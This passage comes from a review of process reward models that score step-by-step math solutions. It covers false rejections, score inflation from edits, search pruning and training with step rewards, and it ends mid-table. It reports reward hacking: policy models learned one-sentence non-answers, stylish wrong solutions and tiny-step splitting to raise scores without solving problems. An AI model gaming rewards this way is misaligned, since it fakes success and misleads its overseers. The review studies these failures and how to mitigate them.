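Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited the structure of solutions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the team had it plant an error near the middle of half of them. After exclusions, 4,687 solutions remained. The team then tried three edits:

- adding steps that restate earlier results, such as "Let me restate what we have so far";
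- reordering steps that do not depend on each other, such as computing b = 5 − 1 before a = 2 × 3 when the solution goes on to add them;
- adding confidence markers, such as "clearly" or "by definition", to the start of each step.

They report two main measures for each PRM. The first is the drop in correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the solutions end in the right answer. The second, which they call the inflation rate, is the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

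| PRM | Correlation before | Loss: restatements | Loss: reordering | Loss: markers | Rises: restatements | Rises: reordering | Rises: markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
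| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

Confidence markers barely changed the correlation between scores and correctness, which is consistent with the small effects of rewording. Reordering mattered most for the Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs, and restatements for the Qwen and DeepSeek ones. The RLHFlow PRM's scores had so little correlation with correctness from the start that the correlation could hardly fall, which makes the model look robust. A general-purpose Llama model prompted to judge the same solutions started at a correlation of 0.340 and never lost more than 0.014.

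How can the Qwen PRM be so sensitive to restatements when extra words made almost no difference in Tiwari and colleagues' test? Part of the answer is probably how the two teams combined the step scores. Shihab and colleagues averaged them. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the edit adds m restatements with an average score of s, the solution's score changes by

m(s − r) / (k + m).

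Take the invented scores for the complement argument: 0.93, 0.31 and 0.88. Their average is 0.71. Adding three restatements that score 0.9 each raises it to 0.80, although the PRM has not changed its mind about any of the original steps. The lowest step score, which Tiwari and colleagues used for the Qwen PRM, would still be 0.31. The product of the step scores would fall from 0.25 to 0.18. So the same padding can raise a solution's score, lower it or leave it alone, depending on how one combines the steps. (Tiwari and colleagues also added words within steps and not whole new steps, so the edits themselves differ.)

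To assess false rejection, we need to know how often the scores of correct solutions fall. The inflation rate counts only rises, which don't harm correct solutions and make false acceptance of faulty ones more likely. We can't infer how often correct solutions lose points from the loss of correlation either, because correlation can also weaken when faulty solutions gain points.

The team gives the direction of the average change only for the Math-Shepherd PRM. Restatements lowered its scores by 0.027 on average, reordering raised them by 0.021 and markers lowered them by 0.003. Since restatements raised the scores of 22.4% of solutions by more than 10%, the rest must have lost at least 0.035 on average for the overall average to fall by 0.027. Some of those were presumably correct, but the team doesn't report how many or how far their scores fell.

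The evidence on reordering is better because the team plotted the Math-Shepherd PRM's scores for correct and faulty solutions separately. Scores for faulty solutions rose while those for correct solutions stayed about the same, which suggests that the main problem with reordering is false acceptance.

The plot poorly fits the team's explanation that reordering adds random noise unrelated to correctness. For noise alone to reduce the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229, its standard deviation would have to be about 1.3 times that of the original scores, and noise that large would have moved the scores of many correct solutions down as well as up.

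Some of the score drops may also have been justified, because an edit can make a solution invalid. Reordering, for example, can make a solution use a result before establishing it. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 1.1% of those with markers. Shihab and colleagues say they filtered out the invalid solutions, but they excluded only 313 of the original 5,000 for any reason, and 11.3% of 5,000 is 565. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, a few hundred invalid reorderings probably stayed in the test, so the figures for reordering may overstate how much PRMs react to harmless changes.

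These reorderings are also mild. The test doesn't cover solutions that depart much further from the usual order, such as one that states the answer 5120 first and justifies it afterwards.

### Several correct methods for one problem

None of these edits changes the method. A PRM could therefore give the same score however the step is presented and still reject the pairing step because such arguments were rare in its training data.

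A search found no study that isolates the effect of the method by scoring several correct solutions to the same problem. The closest is the Multi-Solution Consistency part of *PRMBench*. It contains 165 correct solutions that the reasoning model QwQ wrote as alternatives for problems in the benchmark. The open PRMs averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these, and Math-Shepherd scored lowest, at 86.1.

This is mildly reassuring, since the model that wrote these solutions is not the one that supplied PRM800K. But the benchmark's description of the selection process mentions only removing unreasonable or incorrect solutions, not checking that the methods differ. Two "different" solutions to a problem might both use the binomial theorem. This part of the benchmark also favours PRMs that accept nearly everything, because every solution in it is correct. An RLHFlow PRM scored 99.8 on it but caught only 13%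 of the wrong steps in the benchmark's other tests.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models, not PRMs, mark 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers by language models to the same 14 problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the models'. The team then took 72 answers that Gemini had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping the logic the same. The mark was still off by at least that much on 64 of them.

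So untidy presentation can't be the main reason why students' answers are harder to mark. The errors mostly came from marking too generously, not from rejecting unusual reasoning. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 large disagreements by cause. They put 26 down to how severely to treat an error and 20 down to logical rigour, and in both groups the model was typically too generous. Another 18 involved skipped steps or non-standard formatting that confused the model. No case fell into the team's category for failures to recognise an insight.

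### An experiment that would isolate the method

The missing experiment would use problems with at least two well-known, correct solutions, one common in the PRM's training data and one rare. The sum of k·C(10, k), for example, has a calculus solution and a complement solution. The same writer, human or model, should write both solutions to each problem in the same format, with about the same number of steps and words per step.

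The two solutions also need to be equally difficult, since one method may be harder to follow than the other even on the same problem. Researchers could time experts as they check each solution and keep pairs that take about equally long. They should also measure how often a policy model reaches the correct answer when continuing from each step, because a PRM that estimates the chance of success might give the rarer method a low score if the policy model struggles with it.

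Existing work on mathematical creativity offers a starting point for finding such pairs. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) introduced the CreativeMath dataset and a procedure for separating solutions that are merely correct from those that take a new approach. The paper is about generating such solutions, but the same distinction would help here. *CLAWS* (2025) uses two language models as evaluators, which label a solution as typical or creative only if both agree that it is correct. They are given two reference solutions for comparison.

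That procedure would need two changes. First, human experts or a formal proof system should confirm that the solutions are correct. A language model that can't follow an unusual argument will mark it as wrong and drop it from the experiment, which removes the cases that matter most. Second, the researchers have to measure how rare a solution is in the PRM's training data, because a solution that differs from two references may still be common there.

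The simplest measure is the share of training solutions to similar problems that uses each method. Researchers could also measure how predictable each step is, as Mao and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The probabilities that this model gave to the words of the next step averaged 0.11 for students' erroneous steps and 0.33 for language models' erroneous steps. For a PRM, a language model trained on the PRM's own training solutions would make more sense. Predictability can't replace the first measure, though, because it also depends on wording. When Mao and colleagues rewrote the students' steps in a standard style, their average fell to 0.06.

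The main result would be the difference in false rejections within pairs. Suppose a PRM scores 200 pairs. It accepts both solutions in 140 pairs, rejects both in 20, rejects only the rare method in 30, and rejects only the common one in 10. It therefore rejects 25% of the solutions with rare methods and 15% of those with common methods. The evidence for a difference comes from the 40 pairs with different verdicts. If the PRM were equally likely to reject either method in those pairs, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers should also plant the same kinds of error in both solutions of each pair, to test whether the PRM is better at detecting errors in the method it rejects more often.

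Even then, some other difference between the methods might explain the gap. To test this, researchers could train two PRMs from the same base model on the same problems with equally accurate labels, using mostly calculus solutions for one and mostly complement arguments for the other. If each PRM rejects more of the method that was rare in its training data, rarity is the cause. If both reject the complement argument more often, that argument is probably harder for the base model to process.

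## How one low score can remove a correct solution

The damage from a false rejection depends on how developers use the score. Best-of-N compares only complete solutions, but beam search drops low-scoring partial solutions after every step, so it can discard a correct solution before it is finished. In reinforcement learning, a low score also affects how the policy model solves later problems.

### Combining the step scores

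Best-of-N needs a single number for each solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes using the lowest, the last or the average step score, while Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. Suppose each step of a correct ten-step solution would score 0.95, but the PRM gives one middle step 0.30 because it looks odd.

| Rule | All ten steps at 0.95 | One middle step at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.19 |
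| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the product rule, this correct solution would rank just below a wrong one whose ten steps each score only 0.85, since 0.85¹⁰ is 0.20. The product also falls with length. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77 and twenty give 0.36, so a long solution can rank below a short one even if none of its steps is unusual.

Using only the last score leaves out the odd step's low score in this example, but it isn't always a sensible choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and the minimum suit PRMs that estimate whether each step is correct. If a PRM instead estimates the chance of eventual success, its scores depend on one another and the last one already reflects the whole solution. In their tests, the last score worked much better for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those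 trained on labels from humans or a model judge. PRMs meant to judge correctness therefore tend to work best with the rules that allow one false rejection to eliminate a correct solution.

Scoring a solution by its last step score or by the product of its step scores may make little difference in practice. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the two methods using their own PRM to choose among eight solutions from each of four policy models. Average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

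Developers can also add up the lowest step scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Ding and colleagues found that this picked right answers more often than taking the solution with the highest minimum. In the invented scores for the complement argument, the lowest is 0.31. A wrong solution with a lowest score of 0.5 would beat one such solution, but two of them, both ending in 5120, would have a total of 0.62. Solutions that reach 5120 by calculus would add to the same total.

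### Losing a correct path during a search

Beam search can discard a correct path more easily than best-of-N, because the path has to survive a selection after every step. If it has an independent 80% chance of surviving each selection, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten.

A search needs only one correct path to survive. If three correct paths each have an independent 33% chance of surviving, at least one survives 70% of the time. This favours common methods, because the policy model is likely to start several solutions with the usual method and perhaps only one with a rare one. Scoring a solution by its last step doesn't help either. The complement argument's final step scores 0.88, but the search may have already dropped the path at the pairing step, which scores 0.31.

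*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It assumes that the PRM always prefers an easy branch to a hard, rare one where they split. If each proposed step has a 25% chance of taking the easy branch, at least one of eight proposals will take it 90% of the time. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring proposal will then abandon the hard branch. Because the paper assumes the PRM's preference, its result doesn't measure how often real PRMs behave this way.

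Keeping a few more candidates doesn't always protect a search from misleading scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a worst case for a proof, in which beam search drops every path on the better branch by the halfway point unless the beam is wider than 2^(H/2 − 1) for a response of length H. At a length of 20, the beam would have to be wider than 512 paths.

PRMs often improve real searches despite these losses. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared PRM scores with perplexity, a measure of how predictable the policy model's text is under that model's own probabilities. With four paths in the beam, PRM scores improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points across three policy models, evidently because the PRM removed more bad paths than good ones. Perplexity left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the accuracy of the other two.

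But pruning can lower the best result a search could have achieved. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole response over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. At least one of eight independent responses was correct for 81.1% of problems, compared with 67.3% for eight responses from a PRM-guided search. The guided responses also had only 1.75 distinct answers per problem, compared with 4.31 for the independent ones. The guided search had lost correct answers as well as wrong ones.

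The same study examined stored runs to see when the losses occurred. In 46% of cases at the first stored stage, keeping only the top-scoring candidate removed every path that would have reached a correct answer. At the last stage, the figure was 20%. Early selections seem to be the most dangerous, at least for these models. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which concerns problems with images, found that its PRM also had the highest training error on early steps, so its method starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the solution progresses.

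### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy model writes independent solutions and nothing prunes them. They used versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policy models. They guided beam search with either PRMs trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data or outcome value models, which learn from final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

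Guided search did better than repeated sampling when each method could produce only one solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search then led by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at 4 solutions. At 32, it led that method by about 20 points and PRM-guided search by nearly 30.

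The search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it lost despite using more computation per finished solution. However, high coverage is directly useful only if someone can recognise the correct solution among the 32. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether repeated sampling would still outperform the search if a PRM had to choose a single answer.

To find out why the search failed, the team checked every selection in searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They called a candidate valid if the policy model could reach the right answer from it in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. A failed search counted as a generation failure if some step produced no valid candidates, and as a selection failure if a step produced valid candidates but the search kept none of them.

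Selection failures made up 84% to 89% of the total on GSM8K and 77% to 80% on MATH, but only outcome value models were measured. Yu and colleagues expected generation failures to be similar with PRMs, but they didn't report the percentages for PRMs.

The team did not examine which methods the discarded paths used, so the failures don't show that the search discarded unconventional solutions. Selection failed more often when few candidates were valid, but correct paths can be scarce because a problem is difficult. Like rollout labels, the team's test for a valid path can also miss a correct but unusual step from which the policy model rarely reaches the correct answer.

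The team also held out one difficulty level of MATH from training. For PRM-guided search, this increased the shortfall at 32 solutions only from 43.8 to 46.1 points on level 4 and from 37.8 to 39.1 on level 5, the hardest. Most of the shortfall therefore remained even when the training data included problems of the same difficulty. The PRMs themselves may have contributed to it, since the team noticed noisy and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data. Liu, Gao and colleagues had also found that searches guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM could do worse than majority voting.

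One remedy is to choose candidates partly at random. Yu and colleagues gave each candidate with score v a chance of selection proportional to exp(v/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. A temperature of 10 raised the share of selections that kept a valid path by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 on the held-out levels. If scores run from 0 to 1, the best candidate at this temperature is at most about 11% more likely to be selected than the worst, so nearly random selection kept a valid path more often than choosing the highest-scoring candidates did. The team tested this only on individual selections, not on complete searches.

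### Training on the step scores

Reinforcement learning can make a bias in the PRM part of the policy model. Many studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution i gets a reward rᵢ, from which the method computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy model writes four correct solutions to the sum of k·C(10, k), three by calculus and one by the complement argument. If the reward is the product of the invented step scores, each calculus solution gets 0.91 and the complement solution gets 0.25. The advantage is then +0.58 for each calculus solution and −1.73 for the complement solution, so training makes the model less likely to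 use the complement argument, even though it is correct. If the reward depends only on the final answer, all four get the same reward and the problem has no effect on the model.

The policy model can also learn to get high scores without solving the problem. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested two ways of using PRM scores to train a model on problems with images. One added the average PRM score to the reward for a right answer, and the other rewarded each step separately. Both resulting models were less accurate than a model trained on final answers alone, and both learned to write shorter solutions with fewer steps.

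The team attributes this to the PRM's labels. In a wrong solution, the steps after the first error rarely lead to the right answer, so the PRM learned to give late steps lower scores, even when they are correct. A policy model can then raise its average score by stopping sooner. This is a kind of false rejection, but it discourages long reasoning whether or not the method is unusual.

Tiwari and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only PRM scores as the reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy model learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Using the lowest step score as the reward helps explain this result. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a single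 harmless sentence is the safest response.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the same policy model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward, which was the score of the last step, rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. On 2025 AIME problems, the average score was 0.25 before training and 0.64 after. When the team had the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47. They concluded that style accounted for about 43% of the gain in score.

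Training can find and exploit a preference for particular phrases even if that preference rarely affects ordinary writing. This result therefore need not contradict the editing tests, in which rewording hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions. The large rise in reward with almost no improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence than the low accuracy itself, because such a small model would have solved few AIME problems anyway.

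The reward formula influences which failure occurs. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one way of awarding step rewards led the policy model to write more and more steps, while another led it to put everything into a single step. But the study's best design outperformed training on true final answers, so step scores can be a useful reward if the formula makes these failures less likely.

### Checking the final answer before using step scores

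In mathematics, software can often check the final answer, so a PRM does not need to judge solutions that are already known to reach it. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use this to limit the damage. Their method has three cases:

- If some solutions in the group have right answers and others have wrong ones, it rewards the right answers and ignores the PRM.
- If every answer is right, it also ignores the PRM.
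- If every answer is wrong, it uses the PRM's step scores.

The complement solution that ends in 5120 is now safe. Its reward depends on its answer, however low the pairing step scores.

When the team multiplied the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the products matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems, but many correct solutions to harder problems got low products. Solution length may explain some of these low products, since each additional step lowers the product.

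They still use the PRM when every answer to a problem is wrong, because the final answers then give the policy model nothing to learn from. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems.

In those cases, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares that total with the average across all steps in the group. With the invented scores, the pairing step would get 0.31 + 0.88 = 1.19, so a good continuation partly makes up for its low score. But the sum also favours early steps and long solutions, because more scores go into the total.

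The table shows how the 1.5-billion-parameter model did on MATH problems and on AMC problems, which come from another school competition.

| Reward during training | MATH | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of PRM scores | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product, used only when all answers are wrong | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step credit, used for every group | 34.0% | 7.2% |
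| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Checking the answer first accounts for most of the recovery. It raised MATH accuracy from 14.2% to 39.6% even with the crude product of scores. VeriGate was not the best method in every test. Another method that used only final answers reached 44.4% on MATH. With a 7-billion-parameter policy model, MATH accuracy differed little between methods: 61.7% for final answers, 61.0% for the product and 62.3% for VeriGate.

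Using the product of the step scores also led to wrong solutions that scored highly, and these tended to be longer than low-scoring wrong ones. Tiwari and colleagues found the opposite with the same PRM, a collapse to one-sentence solutions, so a PRM doesn't always push a policy model in the same direction. The two studies used different training problems and combined scores differently.

VeriGate still leaves unusual methods exposed to PRM errors in one case, when every attempt at a hard problem fails. One of those attempts might use a promising but rare approach and make an arithmetic slip near the end. The PRM's scores then determine which of its steps to encourage, and a false rejection could make the policy model less likely to use the approach.

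### Crediting everything before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the final answer decide whether a solution is right. If the answer is right, every step gets full credit, whatever its PRM score. If the answer is wrong, the method uses the PRM only to find the first error. Steps before that point get a credit of 0.5, and those after it get none.

One of their examples compares two ways to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One uses L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the numerator and denominator with their derivatives, and correctly gets 1. The other uses Taylor series, which approximate functions by polynomials. It sets up the series correctly but combines the terms wrongly and gets 3/2. A reward based only on the answer would discourage every step of the Taylor solution. Partial credit still rewards the correct setup, so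 the policy model may later complete the method correctly.

The method also makes some false rejections less harmful. If the PRM flags an error too early, all the steps that receive credit are still correct, whereas flagging it too late gives credit to a wrong step. Partly for this reason, the team chose a cut-off of 0.8 after testing several on 1,700 *ProcessBench* solutions with wrong answers. At that cut-off, the PRM located the error correctly in 63.2% of cases, flagged it too early in 25.0%, flagged it too late in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%.

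Flagging too early still does harm, although the team calls it benign. Suppose the average credit in the group is 0.4. Correct steps before the flag get 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, and correct steps after it get 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Training therefore discourages the falsely rejected steps. A reward based only on final answers would also discourage them, so the PRM leaves this problem uncorrected rather than creating it.

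Liu, Yu and colleagues offer evidence that wrong solutions often contain useful steps. Based on the PRM's scores, 88% of wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of these openings. This comparison favors the openings, because the model got 32 new attempts from each one and so had many more chances overall.

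The policy model also learned to exploit the partial credit by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which put more of the text before the first error. The team reduced this by withholding credit from the last part of the correct text before the error, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. This helped keep solutions shorter, but it also removes credit from some correct steps.

The training method in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.5 if the PRM's score falls by at least 30% from one step to the next. The complement argument would lose half its reward, because its score falls from 0.93 to 0.31. Halving the reward worked better than training on final answers alone, but removing it entirely lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58.2% to 56.3%.

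### What happens to rare solutions in training

Training on final answers can also reduce variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (G. and Henderson, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model became more accurate with this training, but a single solution came to dominate its output. A study of whether PRM reward reduces variety therefore needs to compare the PRM-trained model with one trained on final answers, as well as with the model before training.

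*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains part of the loss mathematically. A correct solution is more likely to gain probability if it was already common. If a policy model uses a method in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts won't include that method 85% of the time. Training can't reward a solution the model didn't write, so a rare method can disappear even if the checker never rejects it.

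PRM scores might make this worse by giving rare methods low rewards, or better by encouraging exploration when all the answers are wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on both possibilities. They trained three Qwen3 models with different rewards, then used the 2024 and 2025 AIME to measure accuracy in a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

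| Reward | 4B base: 1 attempt | 4B base: 128 | 8B base: 1 attempt | 8B base: 128 | 4B instruct: 1 attempt | 4B instruct: 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.5% | 47.0% | 4.4% | 48.6% | 18.6% | 64.1% |
| Final answers only | 15.4% | 49.9% | 19.1% | 53.3% | 28.1% | 68.1% |
| Average PRM score mixed with final answers | 12.4% | 46.5% | 16.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% | 65.3% |
| Credit before the first error | 17.4% | 53.4% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 29.5% | 70.6% |

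Compared with rewarding only final answers, the mixed reward lowered single-attempt accuracy for all three models. With 128 attempts, two of the models solved fewer problems and the third solved about as many. Crediting the steps before the first error improved both measures for all three models. How developers use PRM scores therefore seems to matter more than whether they use them.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that step rewards helped in a different setting, training models to analyse data. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its word choices are, stayed near 0.18 with step rewards but fell to about 0.12 with outcome rewards alone. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose with step rewards but not with outcome rewards.

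None of these comparisons counts distinct correct methods. A model can have high entropy because it words the same calculus solution in many ways, and it can solve more problems in 128 attempts while using only one method for each. G. and Henderson track the number of different correct solutions with a test called ModeBench, but they apply it to models trained on final answers. Running the same test on models trained with PRM scores would show whether false rejections remove correct methods that outcome rewards would have kept.

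The paper's training procedure counters rarity by storing correct solutions and replaying them, so the model trains on a solution it found once as often as on one it found many times. This increased both accuracy and the number of different correct solutions. It should also help preserve a rare method that gets low PRM scores, provided the procedure uses the final answer to decide which solutions to store.

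## Whether better data removes the errors

If biased training data causes false rejections, better data should reduce them even when nothing else about the PRM changes. Developers can test this by keeping the same base model, changing the training examples or labels, and measuring whether the PRM rejects fewer correct but unusual steps. The PRM should also catch at least as many real errors as before, because it could also reject fewer correct steps by accepting everything.

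If training the same model on new data reduces false rejections, the old data caused at least some of them, since the model can evidently learn to accept those steps. If false rejections don't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to follow the steps or the new data may have the same faults as the old.

Published results rarely separate unusual steps from common ones. The closest measure is usually the share of fully correct *ProcessBench* solutions that a PRM rejects, but many papers emphasise F1 instead.

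### How F1 can rise without fewer false rejections

Here is how F1, the harmonic mean of the other two columns, responds to three changes in an invented checker.

| Checker | Errors found | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 60% | 24 |
| Finds more errors | 40% | 60% | 48 |
| Rejects fewer correct solutions | 15% | 90% | 26 |
| Stricter | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Finding more errors doubles F1, even though the checker still rejects 40% of correct solutions. Cutting false rejections from 40% to 10% adds less than two points to F1. The stricter checker has the highest F1 and also rejects the most correct work.

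Ding and colleagues report in *SCAN* that F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 matches the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to act as a checker. That model already accepted 88% to 100% of the correct solutions in each part of *ProcessBench*, but found only 7% to 16% of the errors. Accepting every correct solution would have raised its average F1 by only about 0.1. If this model was the starting point, nearly all of the 39-point gain must have come from finding more errors.

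The final F1 doesn't reveal the false rejection rate either. A checker that finds 45% of errors and accepts 86% of correct solutions scores about 59, and so does one that finds 55% and accepts 64%.

### Showing the checker similar questions and steps

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to help a PRM with unfamiliar material by showing it similar examples. They distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, and illustrate unfamiliar steps with a puzzle that gives the sums of five numbers taken in pairs and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tried out possibilities.

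RetrievalPRM first searches a pool drawn from PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data for similar questions. It compares questions by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It adds the closest questions to the PRM's input, with their solutions and step labels. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps that resemble the one under review, and adds those too. Limiting the step search to similar questions avoids some misleading matches, such as a "p" that stands for a prime in one problem and a probability in another.

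The team fine-tuned four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, with each kind of retrieval switched on or off during both training and testing. They report accuracy on correct solutions separately in an appendix. The last two columns below show those results averaged over the four parts of *ProcessBench*.

| Similar examples shown | Average F1 | Correct solutions rejected | Errors found |
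|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 21.7% | 48.8% |
| Steps | 63.0 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| Questions | 65.0 | 17.8% | 54.0% |
| Questions and steps | 65.8 | 27.1% | 60.2% |

Retrieving similar questions alone raised F1 by 5.1 points, and retrieving similar steps alone raised it by 3.1. Adding similar steps to similar questions gained only another 0.8. If unfamiliar styles of step were the main cause of the errors, similar steps should have helped more than similar questions, and should have added more once the PRM had those questions. The results weaken that explanation but don't rule it out, because the retrieved questions come with worked solutions that also show the PRM relevant steps.

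Giving the PRM only similar steps as examples reduced false rejections by more than a third, and it still found about as many errors. Similar questions helped less. The version with both kinds of example had the best F1 but rejected about twice as many correct solutions as the version with steps alone. A developer who chose by F1 would therefore pick the version that was worst of the four at keeping correct work.

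On these figures, the version with similar steps passes the fixed-checker test, but details of training can matter just as much as retrieval. On OlympiadBench, similar steps reduced false rejections from 31% to 18%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the PRM released with *ProcessBench*, falsely rejected only 13% there without retrieval. It started from the same Qwen model and learned from the same human labels as Zhu and colleagues' version without retrieval, though it also found fewer errors (36% against 47%). If two ways of training on one dataset can differ this much, a single run of each version isn't strong evidence for retrieval.

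Retrieval also depends on having relevant examples in the pool. For the step that pairs each subset with its complement, the closest question might be another binomial sum with a calculus solution. If the pool contains no complement arguments, the step search will return a step that is similar only in wording. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pool is small and that problems with similar wording may need different mathematics.

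### Training on solutions from several models

Developers can also train the PRM on a wider range of solutions instead of retrieving examples. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AURORA* that labels tied to one policy model produce a PRM suited only to that model. They prompted each of several language models to solve every problem in several different ways. This should produce more variety than repeated sampling from one model, though a different prompt may change only the solution's layout.

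Another language model then split the solutions into steps by meaning, so that a model's use of blank lines would not affect the division. A strong language model labelled the steps after being shown the correct answer. The team varied its instructions, for example by changing the worked example or asking it to reread the question. They took a majority vote over repeated judgements for each set of instructions, then averaged the results.

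Suppose the judge accepts the pairing step under three of four sets of instructions. The step gets a label of 0.75, whereas a single judgement might have given it 0. Averaging helps when the judge's mistakes depend on the instructions. If the judge can't follow the complement argument under any of them, it will wrongly reject the step all four times and the label will still be 0.

The resulting PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, can also take the correct answer as an input. This can help it accept an unconventional solution that ends in the correct answer, 5120, but only when someone already knows that answer.

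Tan and colleagues report better accuracy on *ProcessBench* and on their own test of long solutions from varied models. The ablations they highlight concern the combined judgements and the use of the correct answer, so the overall gain can't be credited to the variety of source models. Higher overall accuracy also doesn't establish that the PRM rejects fewer correct solutions. When Ding and colleagues later used Universal-PRM-7B to choose among eight solutions by a Qwen mathematics model, average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting.

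Ding and colleagues also tried several source models. Their smaller dataset has 101,000 examples, all written and labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The larger one adds 97,000 examples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The PRM improved with the larger dataset, and the team credits its greater diversity, but the dataset also nearly doubled in size and both added models were larger than the first. Their main result is an F1 score, which doesn't show how many correct solutions the PRM rejected.

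In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM with rollout labels on solutions from two generations of Qwen mathematics models, each in a 7-billion and a 72-billion-parameter size. Despite this variety, the PRM rejected 72% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. The Qwen models all belong to one family, so this is a limited test, but bad labels seem to have mattered more than the variety of the solutions.

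Researchers could test this directly by training two PRMs from the same base model on equal numbers of solutions to the same problems. One PRM would train on solutions from a single policy model and the other on solutions from many, with the same labeller marking both sets. The researchers could then compare how often each PRM rejects correct steps in solutions by a model that contributed to neither set.

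### Replacing or cleaning the labels

Changing the labels passes the fixed-checker test most clearly. Zhang and colleagues replaced rollout labels with a larger model's judgements on the same 860,000 solutions. They also filtered a bigger collection by whether rollouts and the judge agreed. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling*, Xie and colleagues cleaned the rollout labels for a fixed set of 128,000 solutions by discounting continuations that repaired a step and letting the PRM revise its own labels. Both teams report accuracy on correct solutions separately. These are their results on OlympiadBench.

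| Change to the labels | Correct solutions rejected | Errors found |
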